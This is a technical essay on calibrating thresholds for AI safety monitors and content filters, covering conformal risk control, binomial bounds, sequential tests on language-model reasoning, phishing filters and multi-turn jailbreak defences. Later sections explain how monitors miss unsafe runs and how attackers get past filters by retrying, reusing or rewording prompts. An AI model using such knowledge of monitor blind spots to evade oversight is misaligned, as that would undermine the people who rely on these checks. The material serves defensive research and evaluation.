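The error rate per step doesn't determine how often a monitor interrupts correct solutions. Suppose each step of a correct solution has a 5 percent chance of scoring below the threshold, and one low score is enough to interrupt the solution. If the steps were independent, the monitor would interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of correct ten-step solutions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this calculation for several lengths and gets 23 percent for five steps and 64 percent for twenty. Scores within one output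 are usually positively correlated, which lowers these figures. If nothing is known about the dependence, the rate for ten steps can be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent.

Schirmer and colleagues count at most one error per output. A false alarm is a safe output whose score falls below λ at any step, which happens exactly when its lowest score is below λ. Each output, however long, can therefore be represented by its lowest score, and the binomial bound applies to these scores as it does to any others. This also avoids a problem with independence, because outputs for separately drawn prompts can be independent even though the steps within one output depend on one another.

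The right unit is sometimes larger than a single output. Gao studied agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and counted ten attempts at the same task as one unit. Attempts at the same task are not independent examples, and an operator whose agents retry their tasks has to review alarms for the task as a whole.

Only safe outputs count towards n when the monitor has to limit false alarms. An unsafe output can't cause a false alarm, so it can't help estimate the false alarm rate. Mistral-7B, one of the models in the experiments, solved only 26 percent of its mathematics problems, so 100 labelled answers contain only about 26 correct ones that count towards n.

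Schirmer and colleagues use n in their main text for the size of the whole labelled set. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, their first formula (given below) would allow one false alarm among the 26 correct answers, and the true false alarm rate would average 2/27, or 7.4 percent. The proof requires n to be the number of correct answers, and 26 is too few to allow any false alarms. In their appendix, they avoid the ambiguity by counting only the unsafe outputs when they bound the miss rate.

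### Two rules for the threshold

The operator wants the highest threshold that the false alarm limit allows, because a higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs. R̂(λ) is the share of the n safe calibration outputs that set off the alarm at threshold λ. Schirmer and colleagues compare two rules.

The first is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It chooses

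λ̂ = max { λ : n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε }.

This guarantees that the true false alarm rate, averaged over all possible calibration sets, is at most ε. If k calibration outputs set off the alarm, the condition becomes (k+1)/(n+1) ≤ ε. The rule therefore sets the threshold at the r-th lowest of the n numbers, where r is ε(n+1) rounded down.

In the proof, we rank the next safe output together with the n calibration outputs by each output's lowest score. If the outputs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It can cause a false alarm only if it is among the r lowest, which has probability at most r/(n+1), and this is no more than ε. The extra 1/(n+1) in the formula accounts for the unseen output by assuming the worst case.

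Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any bounded loss that can only fall as the setting becomes stricter, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a program fails to mark. They also show that the rule is not much stricter than necessary, since for right-or-wrong errors with continuous scores the average error is at least ε − 1/(n+1). If the loss does not meet the condition that it can only fall, the rule can fail completely, and they construct a case in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. False alarms meet the condition because raising λ can only add alarms.

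The second rule calibrates with an upper confidence bound, following Bates and colleagues' work on risk-controlling prediction sets. For each threshold, it computes a limit U(λ, n, δ) that lies above the true false alarm rate with probability at least 1−δ, and then chooses

λ̂ = max { λ : U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε }.

This gives the high-probability guarantee of the earlier sections. When U is the exact binomial limit, the rule is the familiar choice of r from the binomial sum. Schirmer and colleagues assume only that the data are exchangeable, which is enough for conformal risk control, but the second rule needs independent examples, as the deck of cards example showed.

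They compute U with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which takes the better of two inequalities for bounded losses. One is the binomial sum multiplied by e, about 2.72. Bates and colleagues, who proposed the bound for general losses, advise always using the exact binomial limit when each outcome is either right or wrong, as it is here. At n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows 35 false alarms in the calibration set, while the exact limit allows 38. The choice of bound therefore accounts for part of the second monitor's conservatism in the experiments.

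### The gap between the guarantees

With ε = 0.05, conformal risk control needs only 19 safe outputs, because 1/(19+1) = 0.05. The threshold is then the lowest score among the 19. The true false alarm rate averages 5 percent over calibration sets, as the guarantee requires. It exceeds 5 percent whenever none of the 19 outputs is among the 5 percent of safe outputs with the lowest scores, which has probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent. For one calibration set in twenty, the rate exceeds 14.6 percent.

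The table shows both rules as the calibration set grows. The high-probability rule uses the exact binomial limit and δ = 0.05. The average false alarm rate under conformal risk control is 5 percent in every row. All figures assume continuous scores.

| Safe calibration outputs | False alarms tolerated, average rule | Calibration sets with a true rate above 5% | Rate exceeded by one set in twenty | False alarms tolerated, high-probability rule | Average true rate, high-probability rule |
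|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | 14.6% | no threshold possible | – |
| 99 | 4 | 44% | 9.0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 999 | 49 | 48% | 6.2% | 38 | 3.9% |
| 9,999 | 499 | 49% | 5.4% | 463 | 4.6% |

With more data, the average rule exceeds ε by smaller amounts, as the naive rule for screening tests does, but not less often. In these rows, the share of calibration sets for which it exceeds ε rises towards one half. With 9,999 safe outputs, even an unlucky operator gets a false alarm rate of only about 5.4 percent, and the high-probability rule, which aims to stay below 5 percent, is on average less than half a percentage point under that level.

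Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same narrowing for partial losses. They used 1,000 calibration images to limit the average share of each gut polyp missed in medical images to 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean missed share was 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. In a task with everyday photographs and 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

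### Which guarantee should an operator want?

The average guarantee needs less data than the high-probability guarantee. At ε = 0.01 it requires 99 safe outputs, compared with 299 for the high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05. Even 99 can be more than are available. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that predict when machines need maintenance. Each calibration used 50 engines, so at a limit of 1 percent the threshold became infinite and the monitor never acted.

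The average rule is also less cautious. With 99 safe outputs, the high-probability rule uses on average only two of the five percentage points of error the operator was willing to accept. Using all five would allow a higher threshold, which would catch more failures. For some operators, the average is also what matters. If a company applies the average rule to separate monitors for a hundred products, each with its own calibration set, some monitors will exceed 5 percent and others will stay below it, but the average over all of them will be near 5 percent.

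An operator with a single monitor cannot rely on such an average and, like the hospital that installs one classifier, depends on the result of one calibration set. Snell and Griffiths (2025) raise this objection in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that an astronaut bound for Mars would care less about the average lifetime of a hypothetical fleet than about the ship he was in.

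Snell and Griffiths measured how often the average rule, conformal risk control, exceeds its target. They used a program that lists the objects in a photograph, set a target for the share of objects it missed, and repeated the calibration on 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration photographs each. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76 percent of splits. A high-probability rule based on Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded it, but its lists were longer, averaging 3.57 labels per photograph instead of 2.93.

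Their own rule exceeded the target in 5.11 percent of splits, close to the intended 5 percent, and averaged 3.04 labels per photograph. Going from the average guarantee to roughly 95 percent confidence added only about a tenth of a label. Most of the extra labels under the Hoeffding rule came from the crude inequality, so they are a poor argument against high-probability guarantees in general.

The method behind the third rule also shows how the two guarantees are related. It sorts the calibration losses and gives each gap between them an unknown weight, the probability that a future loss falls in that gap. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the joint distribution of these weights is known whatever the data look like. Using these weights to average the worst loss in each gap gives a distribution for the expected loss. Conformal risk control requires the mean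 of this distribution to be at most ε, while Snell and Griffiths require its (1−δ) quantile to be at most ε. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), a follow-up, describes the quantile requirement as adding a failure-rate parameter that conformal risk control lacks.

For false alarms, where each loss is 0 or 1, the distribution is the Beta distribution from the binomial bound. If k of the n safe outputs set off the alarm, its mean is (k+1)/(n+1), as in the formula for conformal risk control, and its (1−δ) quantile is the exact binomial limit. Snell and Griffiths' rule therefore chooses the same threshold here as the binomial sum. The dispute is over whether the operator should limit the mean or the (1−δ) quantile.

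With tens or hundreds of safe outputs and a threshold that will stay in place, controlling the upper end of the false alarm rate is better than controlling its mean, because the rate can be two or three times ε even when its mean is within ε. With ten thousand safe outputs, the choice hardly matters. An operator with only 19 can still use the average rule, but it amounts to a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.38.

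Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) note in *E-valuator* that if the false alarm rate is at most ε with probability 1−δ, its average is at most ε + δ. In their experiments, they set ε to 90 percent of the desired average and δ to the remaining 10 percent. For an average of 5 percent, this means ε = 0.045 and δ = 0.005, which requires at least 116 safe outputs. Conformal risk control needs only 19 to guarantee the same average, so bounding the average through ε and δ makes sense only for an operator who also wants the high-probability guarantee.

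### Mathematics answers and the sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 percent of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26 percent. An answer was "safe" if its final result was correct. Another model, o3-mini, judged correctness by comparing the result with the known solution. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is right.

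They compared the two thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that uses a sequential hypothesis test. After each step, it computes how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed solution than in a correct one. This ratio starts at 1. For correct solutions, its expected value after the next step always equals its current value, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/ε therefore limits the false alarm rate to ε, however many steps the solution has. This guarantee requires no δ and no separate calibration of the threshold, but it requires the exact ratio.

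The exact ratio is unknown, so e-valuator estimates it by training a small classifier for each step on labelled solutions. The "anytime" version uses the threshold 1/ε as if the estimate were exact. The "PAC" version sets aside some correct solutions, records the highest ratio each one reaches, and applies the binomial bound to these values, so its high-probability guarantee holds even if the estimated ratios are poor.

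In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, only the anytime version exceeded its limit. The two threshold rules and the PAC version stayed within theirs, with conformal risk control judged by its average. The anytime version's false alarm rate was too high on Mistral's answers at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio, as Mistral's few correct solutions give the classifiers little training data. Sadhuka and colleagues had already found that a randomized variant of the anytime version's threshold exceeded its limit on several datasets.

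These results agree with the theory but hardly test δ. Schirmer and colleagues report ten runs but not the value of δ or the number of calibration outputs. If ten independent calibrations all stay below ε, the binomial rule gives 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 26 percent of calibration sets lead to a violation.

At small ε, the anytime version caught the most wrong answers, but on Mistral it exceeded its false alarm limit. The PAC version and the upper confidence bound caught about equally many, and conformal risk control caught more than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its higher threshold. The simple thresholds raised the alarm after about half of the solution on average, while both versions of e-valuator took considerably longer.

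This advantage in speed is hard to interpret because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong answers that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 50 wrong answers, all halfway through the solution, and another catches the same 50 at the same point and 20 more at the very end. The second monitor's average delay is 64 percent of the solution instead of 50, although it is never slower on any answer. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers in some settings, so part of their delay may come from catching, late, wrong answers that the simple thresholds missed.

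Sadhuka and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about raw scores. They limited the false alarm rate to 40 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. E-valuator caught 78 percent of the failures with an actual false alarm rate of 31 percent, while a threshold on the raw verifier scores, set with the same binomial bound, caught 36 percent with a rate of 12 percent. On MATH, with a different model and verifier and a false alarm limit of 30 percent, e-valuator also stopped failures sooner, after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

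A false alarm rate of 12 percent when 40 percent is allowed suggests that many scores were tied. For two of their three agents, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text, and such a model may repeat a few round numbers. If many correct runs share the same worst score, the threshold has to flag all of them or none. Classifiers that combine the whole history of scores can break such ties. They can also learn that a score of 0.6 means something different at the first step than at the last. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold does not account for this difference. A simple threshold is probably enough when the verifier gives finely graded scores with a similar meaning at every step. Otherwise a learned ratio with the PAC threshold is likely to do better, but it requires some labelled data to train the classifiers.

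### Harmful dialogues and weak signals

The other two experiments concern harmful text. The first used conversations in which hired attackers tried to make a language model misbehave, each rated for how far the attack succeeded. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored the conversation so far after every turn. The second used FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, and a small model that the dataset's creators had trained on it to recognise harm word by word.

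All monitors kept false alarms within their limits on both datasets. The share of harmful outputs they caught came close to 100 percent on FineHarm but levelled off below 80 percent on the attack conversations, so at least a fifth of the successful attacks set off no alarm. The PAC version of e-valuator caught the most on the conversations and the two simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, but the choice among these rules mattered less than the verifier.

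A further test on Mistral's mathematics answers changed only the signal. Running a verifier at every step takes a lot of computation, so the researchers instead scored each step by the probability Mistral gave to the least likely word in it, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of 30 percent, the monitors caught about half of the wrong answers with this signal and more than 90 percent with the verifier.

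Catching half of the failures is not far above chance. A monitor that ignores the text and sounds an alarm for a random 30 percent of outputs catches 30 percent of the failures, and its false alarm rate is exactly 30 percent, so it meets the limit. Both the average guarantee and the high-probability guarantee allow this because they only limit alarms on safe outputs. Similarly, a weak predictor makes the maintenance monitor in *ConfGuard* less able to detect attacks but does not affect the bound on false interventions.

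A monitor that usually ranks unsafe runs above safe ones can still miss them all under a strict limit on false alarms. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was processing. One of them ranked a random unsafe run as more suspicious than a random safe one 92 percent of the time. At the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an unsafe run occurred. The ranking score averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe runs, but a strict false alarm limit puts the threshold among the most suspicious-looking safe runs, and here every unsafe run scored below it. In another of Gao's tests, the calibration set had only 23 independent safe units, fewer than the 29 needed for ε = 0.1 at δ = 0.05, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count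 its lack of false alarms as a success.

### Bounding missed detections

Schirmer and colleagues' appendix reverses the roles. An unsafe output is missed if its score stays at or above λ at every step, and the calibration set now consists of n₀ unsafe outputs. A higher threshold reduces misses, so the operator looks for the lowest threshold that meets the limit. With R̂ now standing for the share of the n₀ outputs that the monitor misses, conformal risk control chooses

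λ̂ = min { λ : n₀/(n₀+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n₀+1) ≤ ε },

and the upper confidence bound chooses

λ̂ = min { λ : U(λ, n₀, δ) ≤ ε }.

Here δ limits the chance that the true miss rate exceeds ε. A small δ matters most in this case because a missed harmful output often leaves no trace in the monitor's records, whereas an operator can learn from user complaints that the false alarm rate is too high.

In the mathematics experiments, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues connect this with Claude's larger share of correct answers. But the false alarm rate is calculated only over correct answers, so having more of them doesn't directly change it. It seems more likely that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct reasoning, which forces the threshold up. Claude also gave few wrong answers, and a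 small n₀ makes both rules more conservative.

When a model rarely produces unsafe outputs, an operator has to label more of its outputs to show that the monitor catches the unsafe ones. At ε = δ = 0.05, the high-probability rule requires 59 unsafe outputs. Collecting them takes about 80 labelled answers for Mistral and about 590 for Claude, and would take about 59,000 for a model that produces one unsafe output in a thousand. The average guarantee reduces these numbers by two thirds.

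Schirmer and colleagues write that they know of no other monitor for language models with a guarantee on missed detections, and that sequential tests like e-valuator can't provide one. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree, saying in a footnote that swapping the two hypotheses is enough. A literal swap would limit the miss rate but lose the early warning, because the test would then accumulate evidence that a run is going well and could flag the other runs only at the end. The binomial bound works better than a swap, so the simple threshold has no fundamental advantage here. The operator can record the highest ratio that each failed run reaches and set the alarm low enough that nearly all of those runs would trigger it.

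An operator can also use one labelled set to bound both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. If only the safe outputs determine the threshold, the holdout method applies to the unsafe ones. Suppose the monitor misses 25 of 100 unsafe outputs. Its miss rate is then at most about 33 percent with 95 percent confidence. If this limit and the high-probability limit on false alarms each have δ = 0.05, both hold with 90 percent confidence by the union bound.

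Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, design their monitor to account for both false alarms and misses. Their method learns readable rules, for example about repeated actions that fail, and adds up the evidence by betting, much as e-valuator does. They prove high-probability bounds on both errors while using the same runs for learning and calibration. To do this, they assume that the learned monitor's behaviour changes little when a few of the training runs are replaced.

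In a test on a programming agent that failed most of its tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs, so about 70 percent of the failures ran to the end without an alarm. It also stopped 3 of 22 successful runs. That is an observed false alarm rate of 13.6 percent, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 32 percent at 95 percent confidence. The monitor saved about a third of the computation, measured in tokens.

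## Filters for harmful prompts and phishing email

Many companies put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts, and mail systems use similar classifiers to catch phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. These filters judge a complete message, so one score and one threshold are enough. Here a higher score means that the input looks more harmful, and the filter blocks any input whose score reaches the threshold. In 2026, three groups of researchers set the threshold in different ways. One placed it at the lowest score of any known harmful example, and the other two used legitimate inputs to limit false alarms.

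### A threshold that misses no known harmful example

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they computed a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score among the known harmful examples, so that the classifier catches all of them.

This is the rule r = 1 with the scores reversed. A new harmful prompt gets through only if it scores lower than every harmful example in the calibration set. If the n examples are independent draws that played no part in training, the miss rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.3 percent.

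Kezins and colleagues claim zero misses only on the observed dataset, which is true by construction. They don't derive an ε, but their data could support one. The classifiers learned from a different dataset, so the harmful examples were held out. There were only 100 of these examples, taken from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic text. If they were a random sample, then with 95 percent confidence the miss rate on similar text is at most 3.0 percent for any one classifier, or at most 4.0 percent for all three at once by the union bound. The examples may not be independent, however, because a program that writes many statements about the same social groups can easily produce near-duplicates.

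The classifiers miss some harmful text at this threshold. Kezins and colleagues also ran them on 10,000 harmful ToxiGen examples and reported the lowest score from each. BERT's was 0.070, below its pessimistic threshold of 0.13. GPT-2's was 0.002 against a threshold of 0.15, and Llama's was 0.003 against 0.80. These misses are consistent with the bound, since a miss rate of 3 percent would allow about 300 in 10,000. The number of misses would have been more informative than the lowest score. Because the threshold was already fixed, the holdout method could have used the number of misses among the other 9,900 examples to set a limit on the true miss rate within about 0.3 percentage points of the observed rate.

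To catch every example, the weaker classifiers had to block many harmless texts. At the pessimistic threshold, BERT blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 blocked 83. At the threshold that best balanced the two errors, BERT blocked 6 and GPT-2 blocked 25. Llama blocked only 3, because its two thresholds were the same. A developer who can accept ε = 0.05 could use the second lowest of the 100 scores as the threshold instead of the lowest, which would probably reduce the false alarms.

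### ConformalGuard and the ties in Claude's scores

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limited the opposite error, flagging legitimate emails, because a security team that reviews every flagged email loses time on each legitimate one. They collected 39,935 emails from four public sources and scored them with a BERT model trained for the task and with two general language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only a prompt asking for the probability of phishing.

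Bista and colleagues set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration. ConformalGuard in effect applies conformal risk control to these emails. At ε = 0.01, it flags a new email if no more than 19 of the 2,000 calibration emails score at least as high. They compared this rule with a threshold tuned on a separate validation set that included 1,705 legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails.

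| Scorer | False alarm rate, tuned threshold | Recall, tuned threshold | False alarm rate, ConformalGuard | Recall, ConformalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Recall is the share of unwanted emails that the filter catches, or one minus the miss rate.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With continuous scores, the true false alarm rate would exceed 1 percent for about 47 percent of calibration sets of this size, and would exceed 1.4 percent for one set in twenty. Keeping the rate at or below 1 percent with at least 95 percent probability (δ = 0.05) would allow 12 calibration emails above the threshold instead of 19.

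Bista and colleagues measured this variation by drawing smaller calibration sets from their 2,000 emails. For BERT, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They report zero with 2,000, but only because every draw then contains the same emails. For continuous scores, the theoretical value with 2,000 emails is 0.22 percentage points.

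The large improvement for Claude probably has little to do with the guarantee. Claude used only 11 different scores, so many emails were tied. If the tuned threshold has an actual false alarm rate of about 4 percent, it should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while the 1 percent target allowed 17. That gap is too large to be due to chance. More likely, the tuned threshold landed on a score that many emails shared, and the rule flagged them all. If so, raising the threshold to the next score would have solved the problem without any conformal method. For BERT, which produced 1,176 different scores, the two rules differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

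Ties also explain GPT-4o's poor recall. It produced only ten different scores, and the only cut-offs that met the limit missed almost half of the unwanted mail. Bista and colleagues then averaged three randomized runs per email, which gave 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2 percent at a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. They would reject the original GPT-4o scorer for this use, even though its guarantee was valid.

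### How many alarms are correct

A reviewer who opens a flagged email wants to know how likely it is to be phishing. This depends on the false alarm rate, the recall and the prevalence π, the share of all mail that is phishing:

share of correct alarms = π × recall / (π × recall + (1−π) × false alarm rate).

Suppose 2 percent of emails are phishing, so 10,000 emails include 200 phishing emails. With the tuned threshold, Claude catches about 188 of them and also flags 392 legitimate emails, so 32 percent of alarms are correct. With ConformalGuard, it catches 175 and flags 78 legitimate emails, so 69 percent of alarms are correct. Reviewers see 314 fewer false alarms with ConformalGuard, but about 13 more phishing emails get through.

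A much larger share of alarms is correct on the test set, because just over half of its emails are unwanted. The share was 96.1 percent without ConformalGuard and 99.1 percent with it. If only one email in 1,000 were phishing, about 10 percent of ConformalGuard's alarms would be correct, although its false alarm rate would still be 0.8 percent.

These calculations assume that Claude's recall is the same for phishing as for all unwanted mail in the test set. Phishing made up only 28.7 percent of the unwanted mail in the collection, and the rest was ordinary spam, so recall for phishing alone could be quite different.

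Bista and colleagues made their own estimate for BERT at a phishing prevalence of 2 percent. False alarms fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, and the share of alarms that were correct rose from 71 to 78 percent. Both thresholds had met the 1 percent target on the test set, so the gain came from a slightly stricter threshold. To guarantee a share of correct alarms, a team also needs a lower limit on recall, which requires held-out phishing emails and an estimate of the prevalence.

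### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz threshold

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained filters without any harmful examples. Their filters learn what a language model's internal activations look like on safe text and flag text whose activations are unusual. In an appendix they propose a way to set the threshold in deployment, which they did not use in their experiments. The developer takes m fresh safe examples and sets the threshold so that at most a share q of them score above it. With probability at least 1−δ, the true false alarm rate is then at most

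q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The second term, the slack, comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the observed and true shares of scores below a threshold. This high-probability guarantee is stronger in kind than ConformalGuard's, but it is loose. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the slack is √(3.69/2,000), or 4.3 percentage points. A threshold that flags 5 percent of the calibration examples therefore has a guaranteed limit of 9.3 percent, while the exact binomial limit is 6.3 percent.

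The table shows how many calibration examples may score above the threshold if the actual false alarm rate must stay below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

| Safe calibration examples | Slack | False alarms tolerated, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | False alarms tolerated, exact binomial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | no threshold possible | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 364 | 463 |
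| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 4,570 | 4,886 |

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this one does not become tighter when errors are rare. To certify a limit of 1 percent, the developer needs at least 18,445 safe examples, compared with 299 under the exact rule. Because only an underestimate of the false alarm rate does harm here, the developer can remove a small part of the slack by using the one-sided version of the inequality. It replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the slack from 4.3 points to 3.9.

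The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold at once, so the developer may choose one after looking at the scores. Tighter methods also allow this. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops one from Simes's inequality that is most precise at low false alarm rates. *Beyond Validity* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest rate this method can certify. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, that rate is 0.46 percent, while the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can't certify a rate below 3 percent. A single threshold fixed in advance at the highest safe score would have a limit of 0.23 percent.

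The miss rate again has no bound. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the more consistent of Chen and colleagues' two methods caught 36 to 72 percent of unsafe examples, depending on the language model. A simple classifier trained on unsafe examples caught 88 to 96 percent.

Specialized filters still miss many harmful requests when they may flag at most 5 percent of safe ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that the filter of that name caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests under this limit, and the next best model caught 66.1 percent. A DeepSeek model caught only 46.6 percent, though it almost matched the Iris filter on F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

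### When people choose their inputs

These bounds apply to inputs drawn at random, but people who want harmful output choose their prompts. They can try many prompts, then reuse and share the ones that work. Suppose a filter misses 0.3 percent of the harmful prompts in the population that supplied the calibration set. If an attacker finds one of those prompts and sends it a thousand times, the filter misses it every time. The guarantee still holds, because it covers random draws from that population and not prompts selected for getting past the filter.

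Even a small ε gives little protection against an unskilled attacker who keeps trying. If the miss rate is 0.3 percent, someone who submits 1,000 random harmful prompts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter. If a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score of n harmful examples, and n new ones arrive from the same source, the lowest score among all 2n is equally likely to be in either half. The chance that at least one new example gets through is therefore 50 percent, however large n is. Because ε is an average, it does not measure the worst case, which the developer needs to know about when a single success does serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon.

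Deliberately rewording prompts can also raise a classifier's error rate. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a classifier on ordinary prompts to sort them into one safe class and 13 risk classes. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent on new ordinary prompts and 59.1 percent on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards.

The objection applies mainly to bounds on the miss rate. Phishers can rewrite their emails without changing what legitimate senders write, so a bound on false alarms stays valid while recall falls. Bista and colleagues make this distinction and exclude robustness to attack from their guarantee. They add that an attacker who could tamper with the calibration emails would threaten the false alarm bound too.

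### Calibrating on attacks

One approach is to calibrate the filter on inputs that attackers produce. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for conversations in which a user tries to obtain a forbidden answer over several turns. It scores the conversation after every turn and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using a collection of malicious conversations, and the share of attacks that succeed is then at most ε, averaged over calibration sets. Conf-Guard is unrelated to ConformalGuard and to the maintenance monitor ConfGuard.

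As with the alarms on language model output, only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so attackers may adapt within a conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the conversations would be exchangeable if a company drew attackers at random from a pool, asked each to do their best, and later faced attackers from the same pool. Companies already hire such people, called red teams, to look for weaknesses.

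The reply answers part of the objection, since ε now refers to people who are trying to break the system. But the guarantee still requires future attackers to resemble the red team, and they aren't sampled from a pool. In one test, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on 10 attack strategies and tested on three others. The attack success rate stayed within its limit in most cases but not all. Zhang and colleagues name the constant development of new techniques as a main limitation. Their attackers also responded to the language model but not to the filter, whereas a real attacker whose conversation is cut off can start again and try something else.

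Human attackers may be harder to stop than automated ones. With the filter set to halt 5 percent of harmless conversations, the best version of Conf-Guard let through 3 to 13 percent of automated attacks. On two datasets built from prompts written by human red-teamers, it let through 20 and 47 percent. The harmless conversations also differed, so the comparison is not exact, but a developer who calibrates only on automated attacks has reason to worry that the filter will miss more attacks by humans.

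Zhang and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds with very few malicious conversations. But with 15 malicious conversations and ε = 0.05, the rule can satisfy the guarantee only by halting every conversation, since even the average guarantee needs at least 19 malicious conversations to avoid this.

### Recalibrating during use

A developer can also keep adjusting the threshold as inputs arrive. In Skalse and colleagues' method, the system usually outputs a set of possible labels for a prompt, but at random it gets the right label from a person instead. It uses those labels to shift towards thresholds that would have done well. In their safety experiment, people labelled about 5 percent of prompts.

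The guarantee needs no assumption about where the prompts come from. For any sequence fixed in advance, even one that an adversary designed with full knowledge of the classifier and the method, the expected share of rounds in which the set contains the right label is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a target that the developer chooses, M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of prompts. Rounds in which the system asks a person count as failures.

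The subtracted term is large for short sequences. With 32 thresholds and the 6,404 adversarial prompts in the experiment, it is 25 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts. The observed results were better than the bound. But the guarantee averages over harmless and harmful prompts, so if harmful prompts are rare, the system could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee, as with the joint error for rare diseases.

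The sequence must also be fixed before the system starts. Skalse and colleagues exclude an adversary who picks the next prompt after seeing how the system handled the last one, as a persistent attacker does. They consider extending the method to such adversaries an interesting problem with well-known conceptual difficulties. Recalibration helps against attacks that spread and recur, because labelled examples of them will eventually turn up, but it does not prevent the first ones from succeeding.

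### Verifying a whole region

Kezins and colleagues wanted a non-probabilistic guarantee for every input in a region. Checking all possible texts is impossible, so they worked with the classifier's last layer, where each text is a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d. The classifier computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, where the weights w₁, …, w_d and the constant b are fixed, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the sum.

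They recorded these numbers for 10,000 harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each direction. (They first rotated the axes to make the box fit tightly, which doesn't change the scores.) The smallest sum anywhere in the box is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

because each direction can be minimized separately. If the score for this sum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. One short calculation thus covers infinitely many points, and it makes no difference who chose them.

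The single boxes, each containing all 10,000 harmful texts, failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds, and so did the smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. The single boxes were certain to fail even without a calculation, because each included texts that the classifier was already known to miss.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the same points and calculated the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold. At the balanced threshold, this was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These figures are again probabilities, but they have no δ and depend on the bell curves being right, which seems doubtful. Llama caught all 100 held-out harmful examples at that threshold. If it caught only 80 percent of such text in general, the chance of catching all 100 would be about two in ten billion. BERT caught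 86 of the 100, far more than the calculated 55 percent. For Llama, the researchers had to use curves that ignore correlations between directions, and they acknowledge that this may misstate the spread of harmful text.

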